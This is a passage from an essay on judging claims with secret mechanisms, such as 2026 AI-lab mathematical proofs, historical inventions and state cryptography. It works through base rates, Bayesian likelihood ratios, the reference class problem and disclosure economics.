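# Reference Classes for Judging Extraordinary AI Claims with Secret Mechanisms

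## Secret mechanisms, base rates and the weight of evidence

In October 2026 OpenAI published a large collection of new mathematical results from an internal model. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the company released the papers with computer-checkable versions of many of the proofs, ten summaries of the model's reasoning and an estimate of the computing power involved, but did not release the model.

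A secret-mechanism claim is a claim that something works, made by a person, company or agency (the claimant) that withholds how it works from the people asked to believe it. Inventors and spirit mediums made such claims long before AI laboratories existed. The laboratories make them in three forms: capability claims (the system can do something), safety claims (the system will not do something harmful, or will do it only rarely) and secret risk demonstrations, in which a laboratory reports having shown that something dangerous is possible but withholds the details.

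Inspecting the mechanism would usually settle whether a claim is genuine, but outsiders can't do that when the mechanism is secret. They have to rely on the track record of similar claims and whatever evidence gets out about this one. The past claims used for comparison are the reference class, and the share of them that turned out to be genuine is the base rate. Most of the difficulty lies in combining the base rate sensibly with the evidence about the new claim.

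### What a claimant can withhold

Secrecy is usually partial. A claimant can withhold the mechanism, which for an AI model means its design, training data and training method. A claimant can also withhold the output, such as the proof or software flaw that the system found, or details of the test, including who chose the problems, how many the system tried and what counted as success.

All three came up when OpenAI announced, on 8 September 2026, that an internal system had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether smooth three-dimensional fluid motion can break down, which had been open for roughly 90 years. The company told reporters on a press call, and at that moment everyone else had only its word, as Stan (2026) described in *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof*. OpenAI kept the model secret but made its output public almost at once. *On the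 Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026), dated the same day as the announcement, contains both a written proof and a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check a proof step by step.

OpenAI also said that the system used 10,000 agents and took 88 hours, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (2026). In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes the company as saying that it had tried the model on every open Millennium problem and a few others, and that checking the proof in Lean took another 17 hours.

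He also quotes a complaint from Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University who had been working on related problems with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, a rival laboratory. The two had put all their drafts into Codex, an OpenAI product. Buckmaster asked whether the model had trained on those drafts or had access to them. Buckmaster reports being told that the model did not look up user data, but getting no answer when he asked again about training.

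The missing facts about the mechanism matter for the bigger claim that the system found the proof unaided. Anyone with a computer can check whether the proof is correct without them.

The October release shows why the test matters too. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the 722 papers, in 372 groups, came from about 4,000 problems. Someone who saw only the papers could not tell whether the model solves nearly everything it tries or yields about one group of results for every eleven problems. That difference doesn't affect whether the proofs are correct, but it does affect how well someone can estimate what the model will do with the next problem.

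### Four ways a claim can turn out

Once the mechanism is revealed or someone tests the claim properly, the claim may turn out to be genuine, overstated, an honest error or fraud. An overstated claim describes a real effect that is smaller or less reliable than the claimant said. An honest error is a false claim that the claimant believed.

Overstatement is the awkward case because it can occur within an otherwise sound claim. In November 2026 Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, until then the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. He had produced it with Anthropic's model Claude and published it only in Lean, as millions of lines of code. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports his stated reason, which was that the written version ran to over 250,000 pages. The organisation behind Lean and the Mathlib Initiative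 confirmed the proof within a day. Alpöge later admitted that the page count was a joke and that the real figure was about 60,000. The proof was therefore genuine, but his reason for not publishing a paper rested on a number more than four times too large.

An outsider who judges a whole announcement as true or false will get a case like this wrong, so each claim needs to be judged separately. The same person claimed "This proof is correct" and "this proof is too long to publish" at the same time, and the two claims deserved different amounts of belief.

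Whether a false claim comes from honest error or fraud affects the arithmetic, because the two leave different evidence. A fraudster can prepare a demonstration so that it succeeds, whereas someone who is sincerely mistaken may fail in front of an audience and is more likely to agree to a test that will expose the mistake.

### What makes a claim extraordinary

An extraordinary claim, in the useful sense, is one with a low prior probability, meaning that it was unlikely before anyone looked at the evidence for it. People also use the word more loosely, such as for claims that are new or that experts dislike.

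The idea comes from eighteenth-century arguments about miracles. In his 1748 essay *Of Miracles*, the Scottish philosopher David Hume argues that people trust witnesses because experience has shown that reports usually match the facts. But experience also shows how often the kind of event being reported happens, and the rarer it is, the weaker the testimony. The testimony is weaker still if the witnesses are few or have an interest in what they affirm. Hume concludes that no testimony can establish a miracle unless its falsehood would be more miraculous than the miracle itself. When someone tells him that a dead man came back to life, he weighs the combined chance of fraud and honest error, that this person should "deceive or be deceived", against the chance that the event happened.

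A low prior can be entirely reasonable even when the claim is true. Hume acknowledged this with the example of an Indian prince who had never experienced frost and refused to believe the first reports of it. Hume says the prince "reasoned justly", even though the reports were true.

In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace illustrated this with a numerical example. Someone draws a ball from an urn containing 999 black balls and one white, and a witness who tells the truth nine times in ten reports that it was white. Laplace calculated that the report has a 9 in 1,008 chance of being true, a little under 1%. If the balls are instead numbered 1 to 1,000 and the same witness reports number 79, the report has a 90% chance of being true, even though that draw is exactly as rare as the white ball.

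The difference lies in what a liar would say. With colours, a liar who has seen a black ball can only say white. With numbers, there are 999 false reports available, and a liar with no favourite would rarely choose 79. So rarity discredits a report only when a lie would naturally take exactly that form. Another of Laplace's cases suits commercial announcements rather well. If the witness has money on 79 and, when lying, would name it one time in nine, the probability that the report is true drops from 90% to 7.5%.

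The American astronomer Carl Sagan made the slogan "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence" famous, using it in his 1979 book *Broca's Brain*, largely about the paranormal, but the idea is older. Daniel Loxton's *Wonderful Phenomena Demand Wonderful Evidence* (2012) quotes the sociologist Marcello Truzzi writing "Extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof" in 1975, and traces similar wording back to an 1824 attack on the Quakers. Loxton also found a 1911 book in favour of spirit photography whose author wrote that extraordinary claims demand extraordinary evidence and believed that he was supplying it. A contributor to a linguists' mailing-list thread, *extraordinary claims extraordinary evidence*, found Sagan's version in the *Washington Post* in December 1977 and quoted Truzzi's account of deriving the phrase from Hume.

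The standard objection to the slogan is more or less that anybody can agree with it, because it sets no standard. In *Do Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence?*, the geoscientist David Deming (2016) points out that Sagan defined neither use of "extraordinary", and that Truzzi's definition, "unexpected", only describes somebody's surprise. Deming thinks people therefore use the slogan against ideas that are merely new. Shiffrin, Matzke and colleagues faced the same vagueness in *Extraordinary claims, extraordinary evidence?* when they debated what standard a journal should set for results that many readers find unlikely, such as the finding that honeybees can do arithmetic. That description leaves open which readers count and how unlikely they must find the result.

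Deming's remedy is to return to a strict reading of Hume. On this reading, a claim is extraordinary only if a large number of observations directly contradict it, and extraordinary evidence is an even larger number of observations that support it. The claim that an aeroplane could fly was never extraordinary by this standard, because the countless stones people had seen fall had no engines or wings.

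Deming is right that novelty is not improbability, but his remedy is harder to accept. On cold fusion, the claim to produce nuclear fusion without extreme heat, he argues that if a new experiment differs from the old failures in even one parameter, the failures no longer count, which leaves one observation in favour and none against. But an outsider has only a report of a success, from a person who may deceive or be deceived, and Deming's count leaves out the reliability of reports, which is what Hume was weighing. It also treats all observations as equal, though some are worth far more than others. It seems better to keep the slogan that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, and to put numbers on both the improbability of the claim and the strength of the evidence.

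### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule is the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, and it is easiest to use with odds. The odds on a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 30% makes odds of 3 to 7, or about 0.43. The rule then says:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

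In symbols, with H for the claim and E for the evidence:

P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not H)]

The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio above 1 raises the odds, and a ratio below 1 lowers them. A ratio of exactly 1 leaves them unchanged, however impressive the evidence looks. Dividing the odds by the odds plus one converts them back to a probability.

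In Laplace's urn, the odds on the white ball, or on number 79, start at 1 to 999. A report of "white" is nine times as probable if the ball is white as if it is not, which raises the odds to 9 to 999. A report of "79" has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 divided by 0.1/999, or 8,991, which raises the odds to 9 to 1. This makes the slogan precise. To raise a one-in-a-thousand claim to 90%, evidence has to be about 9,000 times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. A claim that starts at 30% needs a ratio of only 21 to reach 90%.

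### An illustrative example

The numbers in this example are invented. A company announces a device and will not explain how it works. Twenty earlier announcements look comparable, and 6 of those turned out to be genuine, so the starting odds that the device is genuine are 6 to 14.

The next piece of evidence is the company's secrecy. Suppose that 72% of claimants with something genuine would keep the mechanism secret, and 80% of the others would. The company then stages a successful controlled demonstration, in which the claimant chooses the place, the inputs, the instruments or the moment. Finally, the device passes a blind test, which outsiders run without letting the company see the answers.

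| Evidence | Probability if true | Probability if false | Likelihood ratio | Odds afterwards | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate, 6 in 20 | – | – | – | 0.43 | 30% |
| Secrecy about the mechanism | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.39 | 28% |
| Success in a controlled demonstration | 0.95 | 0.70 | 1.36 | 0.52 | 34% |
| Success in an outsider-run blind test | 0.90 | 0.05 | 18 | 9.4 | 90% |

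After the announcement, the secrecy and a successful demonstration, the probability that the claim is true has risen from 30% to 34%. The blind test accounts for nearly all the remaining increase. Without the secrecy and the demonstration, the test alone would raise the probability from 30% to 89%.

A genuine device is slightly less likely to pass the blind test than to succeed in the demonstration (0.90 against 0.95). The test is still much stronger evidence, because a false claim would so rarely pass it. How far a result moves the odds usually depends on how likely it would be if the device didn't work, but people who watch a good demonstration tend to ask how likely it would be if the device did work.

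The result also depends on the base rate. If only 1 of the 20 earlier claims had been genuine, the same evidence would have given this one a 54% probability of being genuine. If the starting probability had been one in a thousand, the evidence would have raised it to about 2%.

### When the factors may be multiplied

Multiplying the ratios is legitimate only if the pieces of evidence are independent given the truth of the claim. In other words: suppose you already knew that the device was genuine. Learning that the demonstration had gone well should then tell you nothing further about how the blind test would go. The same has to hold if you knew that the claim was false. (Without that knowledge the two results will of course be related, since each makes the claim likelier. That does no harm.)

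The condition fails easily. If the company successfully repeats its demonstration ten times, multiplying ten factors of 1.36 gives about 21, which is higher than the figure for the blind test. That is clearly wrong, because ten demonstrations under the claimant's control are weaker evidence than one proper test.

The calculation goes wrong because "false" covers both fraud and honest error. The 0.70 figure could be the average of a 90% success rate for fraudsters' demonstrations and a 50% rate for those of honestly mistaken claimants, with the two groups equally common. Most false claims that pass one demonstration are then frauds, which will probably pass the next. Over ten successful demonstrations, the correct ratio is about 3.4. This still assumes that each of a fraudster's demonstrations succeeds or fails independently. If all ten use the same reliable trick, the later ones add almost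 no evidence.

Secrecy and the demonstration can overlap in the same way. A hidden mechanism makes a trick easier to perform, so among false claims with secret mechanisms the chance of a successful demonstration may be higher than 0.70. If it is 0.85, the demonstration's ratio falls to 1.12. A mistake of this kind would matter most for the blind test. If the method that made a false claim succeed in the demonstration, such as a concealed signal, also worked in the blind test half the time, the chance of a false claim passing that test would rise from 0.05 to 0.50. The test's ratio would then drop from 18 to 1.8, and the claim's final probability would be 49% instead of 90%.

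The base rate can also overlap with the evidence. If all twenty earlier claimants kept their mechanisms secret, then 6 in 20 is already the success rate for secret claims, and multiplying by 0.9 counts the secrecy against the company twice. Whether to include that factor depends on which cases make up the twenty.

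## How to choose the class of past cases

The worked example started with twenty comparable announcements already chosen. Anyone judging a real claim has to choose the comparable cases first, and different choices give different base rates.

### The reference class problem

The logician John Venn described the difficulty in *The Logic of Chance*, first published in 1866. Suppose that living in Madeira harms nine in ten Englishmen but helps nine in ten people with consumption (tuberculosis), and a doctor is deciding whether to send John Smith, an Englishman with consumption, to live there. The move has a 10% chance of helping him based on the record for Englishmen and a 90% chance based on the record for consumptives, and neither figure is wrong. The doctor needs a figure for consumptive Englishmen, but there may be too few of them to calculate one.

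In *The Theory of Probability* (1949), the German philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach proposed using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. This rule is sensible, but it often stops giving guidance early, because each extra detail shrinks the class and a full description of a case leaves a class of one. Two classes can also be about equally narrow and still give different rates, as Smith's do.

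In *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007), the philosopher Alan Hájek argues that nobody avoids the reference class problem by changing the definition of probability. Someone who thinks of probabilities as personal degrees of belief still has to decide which frequencies should guide them. Hájek holds that probabilities are conditional from the start. Smith has one chance of benefiting given that he is English and another given that he is consumptive, and there may be no further fact about his chance without such a condition. The modest practical advice for an outsider is to state the class along with the number.

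Roth and Tolbert (2025) argue in *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* that the problem is less serious for someone who makes many predictions at once, but that purely statistical tools cannot solve it for one individual. Claims with secret mechanisms mostly come up one at a time, so better statistics won't solve the problem for them.

### The outside view

Base rates are still worth the trouble, as the psychologist Daniel Kahneman illustrates with a story in *Beware the 'inside view'*. In the 1970s he led a team that was writing a school textbook on decision making for the Israeli Ministry of Education. After about a year he asked everyone to write down how long the rest would take, and the answers clustered around two years. He then asked the team's curriculum expert, Seymour Fox, how similar teams had fared. Fox, whose own estimate had been as optimistic as everyone else's,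 said that about 40% of such teams had never finished and that the others had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later, but the ministry never used the book.

Kahneman and Amos Tversky called a forecast based on the details of a project the inside view, and one based on the record of similar projects the outside view. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, describe how decision makers in general take the inside view, treating each problem as unique and neglecting the statistics of the past. Planners have since turned the outside view into a procedure called reference class forecasting. According to *From Nobel Prize to project management*, the American Planning Association recommended in 2005 that planners use it in addition to traditional methods.

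Kahneman treats the outside view as a baseline that forecasters should then adjust for what they know about the particular case. Likelihood ratios make this adjustment. Kahneman says the method works "if the reference class is properly chosen". Fox could choose one easily because he knew of several teams doing nearly the same job.

In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2010) describes a dispute over which class to use when judging whether AI that improves itself would transform the world. One blogger put the idea in the class of beliefs in a coming new world, and gave that class a success rate of 0%. The economist Robin Hanson compared it with earlier jumps in growth, such as farming and industry, and predicted an economy that doubles every week or two. Yudkowsky preferred to compare it with the origin of life and the arrival of human design, which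 suggest that people who expect business as usual will look foolish. He calls this kind of dispute "reference class tennis", in which each side can choose a class that supports what it already thought. Choosing a class requires judging which details matter, so the outside view depends on an inside view, a worry that *Multitudinous outside views* also raises.

Yudkowsky would limit the method to cases where the new case differs from the old ones no more than they differ from one another. Hanson had already rejected a similar demand in a 2005 mailing-list exchange, *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*. He wrote that comparisons can be useful without such close similarity. For claims that supposedly resemble nothing before them, he suggested using the class of past predictions about events that the forecasters called unprecedented.

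Hanson has a point, since many claimants say that no precedent applies to them. But a base rate from a loosely defined class has little bearing on the claim in question. Hardly any secret mechanism would pass Yudkowsky's barrel test, so the test seems too strict as a condition for using base rates at all. It works better as a guide to how readily evidence about the particular case should override them.

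### Twenty secret claims and how they ended

The table lists twenty secret-mechanism claims from outside AI. "Commercial" means the claimant hoped to make money from the secret. "State" means a government backed the claim. The times to resolution are approximate. For GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, the time runs from the discovery because the agency made no public claim until the end.

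| Claim | Field | Kind | Reason for secrecy | Best test passed | Time to resolution | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chamberlen forceps, 1600s | Obstetrics | Commercial | Family income | Long use in practice | Over 100 years | Genuine |
| Roonhuysen's lever, 1690s | Obstetrics | Commercial | Income | Long use in practice | 60 years or more | Genuine |
| Orffyreus's wheel, 1717 | Perpetual motion | Commercial | Wanted payment first | Kept turning for weeks in a sealed room | 10 years | Fraud |
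| The Turk, 1770 | Chess automaton | Commercial | Showman's secret | Beat skilled players | Over 60 years | Fraud |
| Redheffer's machine, 1812 | Perpetual motion | Commercial | Risk of damage to the machine | None | 1 year | Fraud |
| Morton's ether, 1846 | Anaesthesia | Commercial | Patent | Surgery before Boston doctors | Weeks | Genuine |
| Keely's motor, 1872 | Free energy | Commercial | Trade secret | None run by outsiders | 26 years | Fraud |
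| Koch's tuberculin, 1890 | Medicine | Commercial | Work unfinished | Koch's own animal trials | Under 1 year | Honest error |
| Wright brothers' aeroplane, 1905 | Aviation | Commercial | Wanted a sale first | 24-mile flight before local witnesses | 3 years | Genuine |
| Starlite, 1990 | Heat-resistant plastic | Commercial | Fear of copying | Laboratory heat tests | – | Unresolved |
| ADE 651, 2000s | Bomb detection | Commercial | Trade secret | None | Several years | Fraud |
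| Theranos, 2013 | Blood testing | Commercial | Trade secret | US clearance of one test | 2 years | Fraud |
| Huemul project, 1951 | Nuclear fusion | State | National secret | None | Under 2 years | Probably honest error |
| GCHQ's public-key cryptography, 1970 | Cryptography | State | National security | Independent rediscovery | 28 years | Genuine |
| DES design, 1975 | Cryptography | State | National security | Resisted an attack published in 1990 | 19 years | Genuine |
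| NSA's public-key cryptography, 1960s | Cryptography | State | National security | None | – | Unresolved |
| Skipjack, 1993 | Cryptography | State | Classified design | Review by five outside experts | 5 years | Genuine |
| Dual_EC_DRBG, 2006 | Random numbers | State | No account of its constants | Approval as a standard | 7 years | Fraud (apparent back door) |
| Tartaglia's cubic formula, 1535 | Mathematics | Other | Advantage in contests | Solved 30 problems set by a rival | 10 years | Genuine |
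| Kaminsky's DNS flaw, 2008 | Internet security | Other | Time for repairs | Private briefing of experts | 2 weeks | Genuine |

Nine of the 18 resolved claims were genuine, a base rate of 50%. The rate was 36% for commercial claims (4 of 11) and 60% for state secrets (3 of 5).

Those figures support only weak conclusions. IBM designed DES, an encryption standard, with advice from the US National Security Agency (NSA), so someone else compiling the list could reasonably classify it as commercial. Moving that one case raises the commercial share to 42% and lowers the state share to 50%, which cuts the gap between them from 24 percentage points to 8. Even if the cases were a random sample, standard 95% intervals would run from about 15% to 65% for the commercial rate (4 in 11) and from about 23% to 88% for the state rate (3 in 5).

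How much the choice of class matters depends on the evidence that comes next. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 raises a claim's probability from 36% to 63%, or from 60% to 82%, so two people who started with different classes would still disagree noticeably. The blind test in the worked example had a ratio of 18, which would bring them to 91% and 96%, so arguing about reference classes is mostly worthwhile when nobody can run a good test.

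### Why such a list is biased

The bigger trouble with the table is that its cases are not a random sample. They are claims that people still remember as secrets, and the distortion follows a simple formula:

odds in the list = true odds × (share of genuine secrets that reach the list / share of false ones that reach it)

An even split between genuine and false claims on the list means that 75% of all claims are genuine if false claims are three times as likely to reach the list, and 25% if genuine claims are three times as likely to reach it.

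Frauds are more likely to be remembered because they end in trials and make good books. A secret method that works tends to become an ordinary product once it is revealed, and few people who have heard of ether know that its promoter tried to hide what it was. But dull failures are forgotten too, because an inventor whose secret engine never ran and who quietly went broke leaves little for a historian to find. It's hard to say which effect is larger.

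The Chamberlen forceps were a genuine secret that could easily have been judged false. Historians usually credit the instrument, which grips the baby's head in a difficult birth, to Peter Chamberlen the Elder, who died in 1631. His family kept it secret for over 100 years, according to the Science Museum Group's *Chamberlen-type obstetrical forceps*. In 1670 his relative Hugh Chamberlen went to Paris to sell the secret, and tried to deliver the baby of a patient of François Mauriceau, a leading obstetrician. The patient had rickets, which can deform the pelvis. Chamberlen failed and fatally ruptured her uterus (Phillips, 1935, *Men-Midwives of the past*).

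A Parisian doctor who heard about this failure would have had good reason to dismiss the Chamberlens as quacks. Yet the failure was weaker evidence than it looked, since an instrument that worked in many difficult births might still have failed with such a patient. Gooch's *A Practical Compendium of Midwifery* describes forceps found beneath a trapdoor in the family's old house in Essex, together with a petition to the House of Commons. In the petition, a Chamberlen said that he and his sons could deliver women without injury to mother or child, and hinted that he would disclose the method for money. This would not have helped a doubter either, because a fraud could have sent the same petition.

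The Science Museum Group also reports a belief that Hugh sold the secret to the Dutch obstetrician Hendrik van Roonhuysen in 1692. A secret lever for difficult births came to be known by Roonhuysen's name. In 1782, a reviewer of Herbiniaux's *A Treatise on Different Laborious Deliveries and on Polypi of the Uterus* described the lever as celebrated and very profitable. If it came from that sale, one secret appears twice in the table, and the commercial share should be 3 in 10.

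GCHQ's secret could not have appeared on an outsider's list at all. In conventional cryptography, two people who want to exchange coded messages must first share a secret key. Public-key cryptography removes that need, because the recipient can publish one key for encoding messages while keeping another for decoding them. James Ellis proved in January 1970 that this was possible in principle. He imagined three enormous look-up tables, which an eavesdropper may also own:

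- The recipient uses one table to turn a private random number into a public one.
- The sender uses another to combine the public number with the message.
- The recipient uses the last table, along with the private number, to get the message back.

If the tables are large and random enough, an eavesdropper can't work backwards. In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, Ellis says that the idea came to him in bed and the proof took a few minutes. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical version in November 1973, based on the difficulty of splitting a large number into its prime factors. Another colleague, Malcolm Williamson, then found a way for two people to agree on a secret key in public. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea and a method like Williamson's in 1976. A year later, three researchers at MIT described RSA, which is essentially Cocks's method.

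GCHQ stayed silent until December 1997. *The Alternative History of Public-Key Cryptography* (Singh, 1999) reports that managers had considered going public in 1984 but backed off during the controversy over *Spycatcher*, a retired intelligence officer's memoir. Ellis died less than a month before Cocks told the story at a conference.

By then anyone could check the mathematics, but the claim to have found it first still depended on GCHQ's word. *Going to war over prime numbers* (Campbell, 1999) reports that the agency put papers on the web but would not supply the originals, which the historian Judith Field called "thoroughly unsatisfactory". Diffie accepted the claim anyway. He had heard a rumour years earlier and visited Ellis in 1982 to ask about it. Singh quotes Ellis's eventual answer, "you people did much more with it than we did". *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* (Schneier,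 1998) reports that experts thought the claim valid.

The NSA's rival claim is unresolved. Bobby Inman, as its director, said the agency had public-key cryptography a decade before Diffie and Hellman, but he offered no proof. In *The Prehistory of Public Key Cryptography*, Bellovin finds some support for him. A retired NSA official traced the invention to a 1962 presidential memorandum on controlling nuclear weapons, and a secure telephone project that used the technique apparently began in the mid-1970s. Schneier points out that nobody built the telephone until the 1980s, well after the academic work. Campbell suspects the NSA could have learned the idea from GCHQ. An outsider listing past cases in 1985 would therefore have included Inman's unsupported claim but missed Ellis's, which had better evidence.

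Other agencies may be keeping discoveries like his secret, but they may also be keeping failures secret, so it is impossible to correct for the missing cases.

### Laws and trends

Sorting claims by who makes them therefore gives only a rough starting point. It is more useful to sort them by what would have to be true for them to hold, and in particular by whether they contradict a well-tested law or extend a measured trend.

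A perpetual-motion machine would have to produce energy from nothing. The table contains three claims to have built one, by Orffyreus, Redheffer and Keely, and all were frauds. Laplace's rule estimates the chance that the next trial will succeed by adding one to the number of successes and dividing by the number of trials plus two. With no successes in three trials, it gives the next machine a 20% chance. That is far too high, because the estimate leaves out the enormous body of evidence for the conservation of energy, which applies however honest the inventor is. If that evidence leaves a one-in-a-million chance, passing a blind test with a likelihood ratio of 18 raises it only to about 1 in 56,000.

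A trend can make a surprising announcement rather ordinary. Armstrong (2017), in *The Outside View isn't magic*, uses the example of Moore's law, the growth in the number of components on a computer chip, which persisted for decades through several changes of technology, though he finds no clear cause for it. A chip company that had announced the next step while hiding its manufacturing method would have deserved considerable trust. Armstrong is much more suspicious of trends drawn through a handful of distant events, such as Hanson's jumps in growth, because a pattern in so few points may be a coincidence.

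One decent objection to this division is that people mistake assumptions for laws. Ellis writes that before his discovery it was "obvious to everyone, including me" that secure communication needed some prior secret. When Cocks explained his method to Williamson, Williamson didn't believe it and spent five hours at home looking for the flaw. He later wrote in a GCHQ report that he had come to doubt the whole theory. An outsider in 1973 could easily have classed the claim with perpetual motion. The difference is that nobody had ever proved or seriously tested the need for a shared secret. Ellis's colleague Richard Walton told Singh that there was "no theorem" requiring one. The division therefore depends heavily on whether a law is "well-tested", and a person who invokes a law should be able to name the tests.

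Trends have a different weakness because frauds can follow them too. Theranos promised blood tests from smaller samples, which sounded like the next step in a familiar kind of progress. Laplace's witness with money on number 79 raises the same problem. A liar with something to gain will tend to choose a claim that people are ready to believe, so a good fit with the trend doesn't rule out a lie.

Many claims fit neither description. Forceps broke no law and continued no measured trend, and much the same is true of ether. For claims like these, an outsider can only use the rough shares in the table. It still makes sense to ask about laws and trends first, because the evidence for them doesn't depend on which inventors people happen to remember.

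### Start-up, classified programme or next point in a series

An AI laboratory's announcement could belong to any of these classes. The laboratory has investors to impress, as Theranos did, and may have security reasons for hiding its methods, as GCHQ did. The announcement may also be the latest in a run of similar results.

Suppose a laboratory says its secret model has proved another famous conjecture but has not yet released the proof. The claim has a 36% chance of being genuine based on the commercial class and a 60% chance based on the state class. A third class contains the announced proofs of the Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis. Both turned out to be correct, and two successes out of two give 75% under Laplace's rule.

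The series is probably the best choice. It's the narrowest class with any checked results, as Reichenbach's rule requires, and it comes closest to Yudkowsky's barrel. Keely's motor has very little to do with whether a model can prove theorems. Two cases are a thin record, though. A forgotten failed announcement would count against that record, but problems the laboratories tried and failed to solve don't, because the class consists of announcements, not attempts.

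The same series can't support every other claim in the announcement. Computers checked only the proofs, so a new claim that a model worked unaided would have no record of checked claims behind it. The commercial class is a better starting point for that claim, since the laboratory has a financial stake in the answer.

The size of the claimed gain also matters. If a company's models have gained between 2 and 6 points on some test with each release, a secret model that gains 5 fits the trend. A gain of 40 would be off the trend, though it wouldn't break any law of nature. A claim of a 40-point gain therefore belongs in the middle with the forceps, where the table supports a starting range of perhaps 35% to 60% but nothing more exact.

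## What silence and the reason given for it show

In the worked example, the company's secrecy had a likelihood ratio of 0.90, so it hardly changed the odds. Economists have a well-known argument that silence should count for much more. In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued that if a seller could easily prove a product's quality and doesn't, buyers should assume the worst.

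### Why silence should give a bad claimant away

Suppose five companies sell devices with quality scores from 1 to 5, one company at each score. Each company knows its own score and can prove it for free, but can't fake a proof. Buyers pay whatever they expect a device to be worth.

If all five companies stay silent, buyers assume each has the average score, 3. The company with a 5 then does better by proving its score. The four silent companies now average 2.5, so the company with a 4 does better by proving its score too. That lowers the average of the rest to 2, which gives the company with a 3 a reason to speak, and then to 1.5, which gives the company with a 2 a reason. Only the worst company is left, and buyers can infer from its silence that its score is 1. Economists call this process unravelling.

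Real markets don't unravel this completely. In 1998 the US National Restaurant Association strongly opposed a rule that would make restaurants in Los Angeles County display their hygiene grades. If the argument worked perfectly, every restaurant except the dirtiest would have had a reason to display its grade anyway, and the association would have had little reason to oppose the rule.

The argument from silence works only if buyers know that the company has a proof to show. The accounting theorist Ronald Dye pointed out in 1985 that a manager may be silent because he has no information. A company with bad test results can then stay silent too, and buyers can't tell it from one that never ran the test.

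### When proof is costly

For secret mechanisms, a more important weak point is the assumption that proof is free. Robert Verrecchia dropped this assumption in 1983, in a model of a manager who knows what an asset is worth and decides whether to publish the information. Because disclosure has a cost, the manager discloses information above some threshold of quality and withholds the rest, as Zhu (2015) summarises the result in *Discretionary Disclosure*. People who use the model often interpret the cost as the advantage that publication would give competitors, which is roughly what a company means by a trade secret.

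The arithmetic is simple if quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and disclosure costs an amount c. A company that discloses quality q ends up with q − c. A silent company gets the average quality of all the silent companies. If everyone below a threshold T stays silent, that average is T/2. A company exactly at the threshold does equally well either way:

T − c = T/2, so T = 2c

With a cost of 0.2, companies with quality below 0.4 stay silent, and their average quality is 0.2. With a cost of 0.5 or more, every company stays silent. Their average quality is then 0.5, which buyers would have assumed about any company anyway, so buyers learn nothing from silence.

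The model can also supply likelihood ratios. In the last column of the table, a claim counts as genuine if its quality is above 0.5.

| Cost of disclosure | Share who stay silent | Average quality of the silent | Likelihood ratio of silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20% | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 40% | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 60% | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 0.4 | 80% | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 100% | 0.5 | 1 |

When disclosure costs little, every genuine claimant discloses, so silence shows that the claim is false. A ratio of 0.90, like the one in the worked example, requires a disclosure cost of 0.475, which is nearly as much as an average product is worth. Publishing the design of a valuable machine might cost about that much, but letting someone check whether the machine works would cost far less.

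How much silence counts against a claim depends on what the claimant is withholding. A company can have an excellent reason to hide its design and no reason to hide its test results, so the two silences should be assigned different likelihood ratios.

### Whether people draw the inference

Unravelling also requires the audience to treat silence as a bad sign. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this with a laboratory game. A sender saw a secret number from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and could either show it to a receiver or stay silent, but could not lie. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more when their guesses were accurate, while senders earned more when those guesses were high.

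The senders were therefore in the same position as the five companies. In theory, they should have disclosed every number from 2 upwards, and receivers should have treated silence as a 1. In practice, senders disclosed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones, and many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence unless they repeatedly learned how their guesses had turned out. Jin and colleagues also asked players what they expected others to do. Senders' expectations of how receivers would guess were right on average, and were strongly related to how much the senders withheld.

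A receiver who draws no conclusion from silence would guess 3, the average of all the numbers. If senders hide every 1 and 2 and show the rest, that is twice the correct guess of 1.5. An outsider who always assumes the worst also makes a mistake, because mediocre claimants, as well as bad ones, have a reason to keep quiet when their audience is gullible.

The finding about feedback is discouraging for anyone judging secret mechanisms. Laboratory players can find out within minutes whether they guessed well, but the historical claims in the table of twenty took between two weeks and more than a century to resolve. Most people who judged those claims therefore had very little chance to learn from their mistakes.

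### Arrow's paradox and Morton's ether

Honest inventors face a problem with disclosure that the American economist Kenneth Arrow described in a 1962 essay on invention. A buyer can't know what information is worth until he has it, "but then he has in effect acquired it without cost". In the terms of Verrecchia's model, explaining an idea can cost the inventor nearly everything the idea is worth, and silence about how it works is then close to worthless as evidence.

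Patents are the usual remedy because they let an inventor publish an idea and still stop others from using it. They work badly when an idea is easy to copy and copying is hard to police, as the Boston dentist William Morton discovered. On 16 October 1846 he anaesthetised a patient at Massachusetts General Hospital while the surgeon John Collins Warren operated on a tumour in the patient's neck. Morton called his preparation Letheon, but it was ether, a familiar liquid that he had coloured and scented to disguise it.

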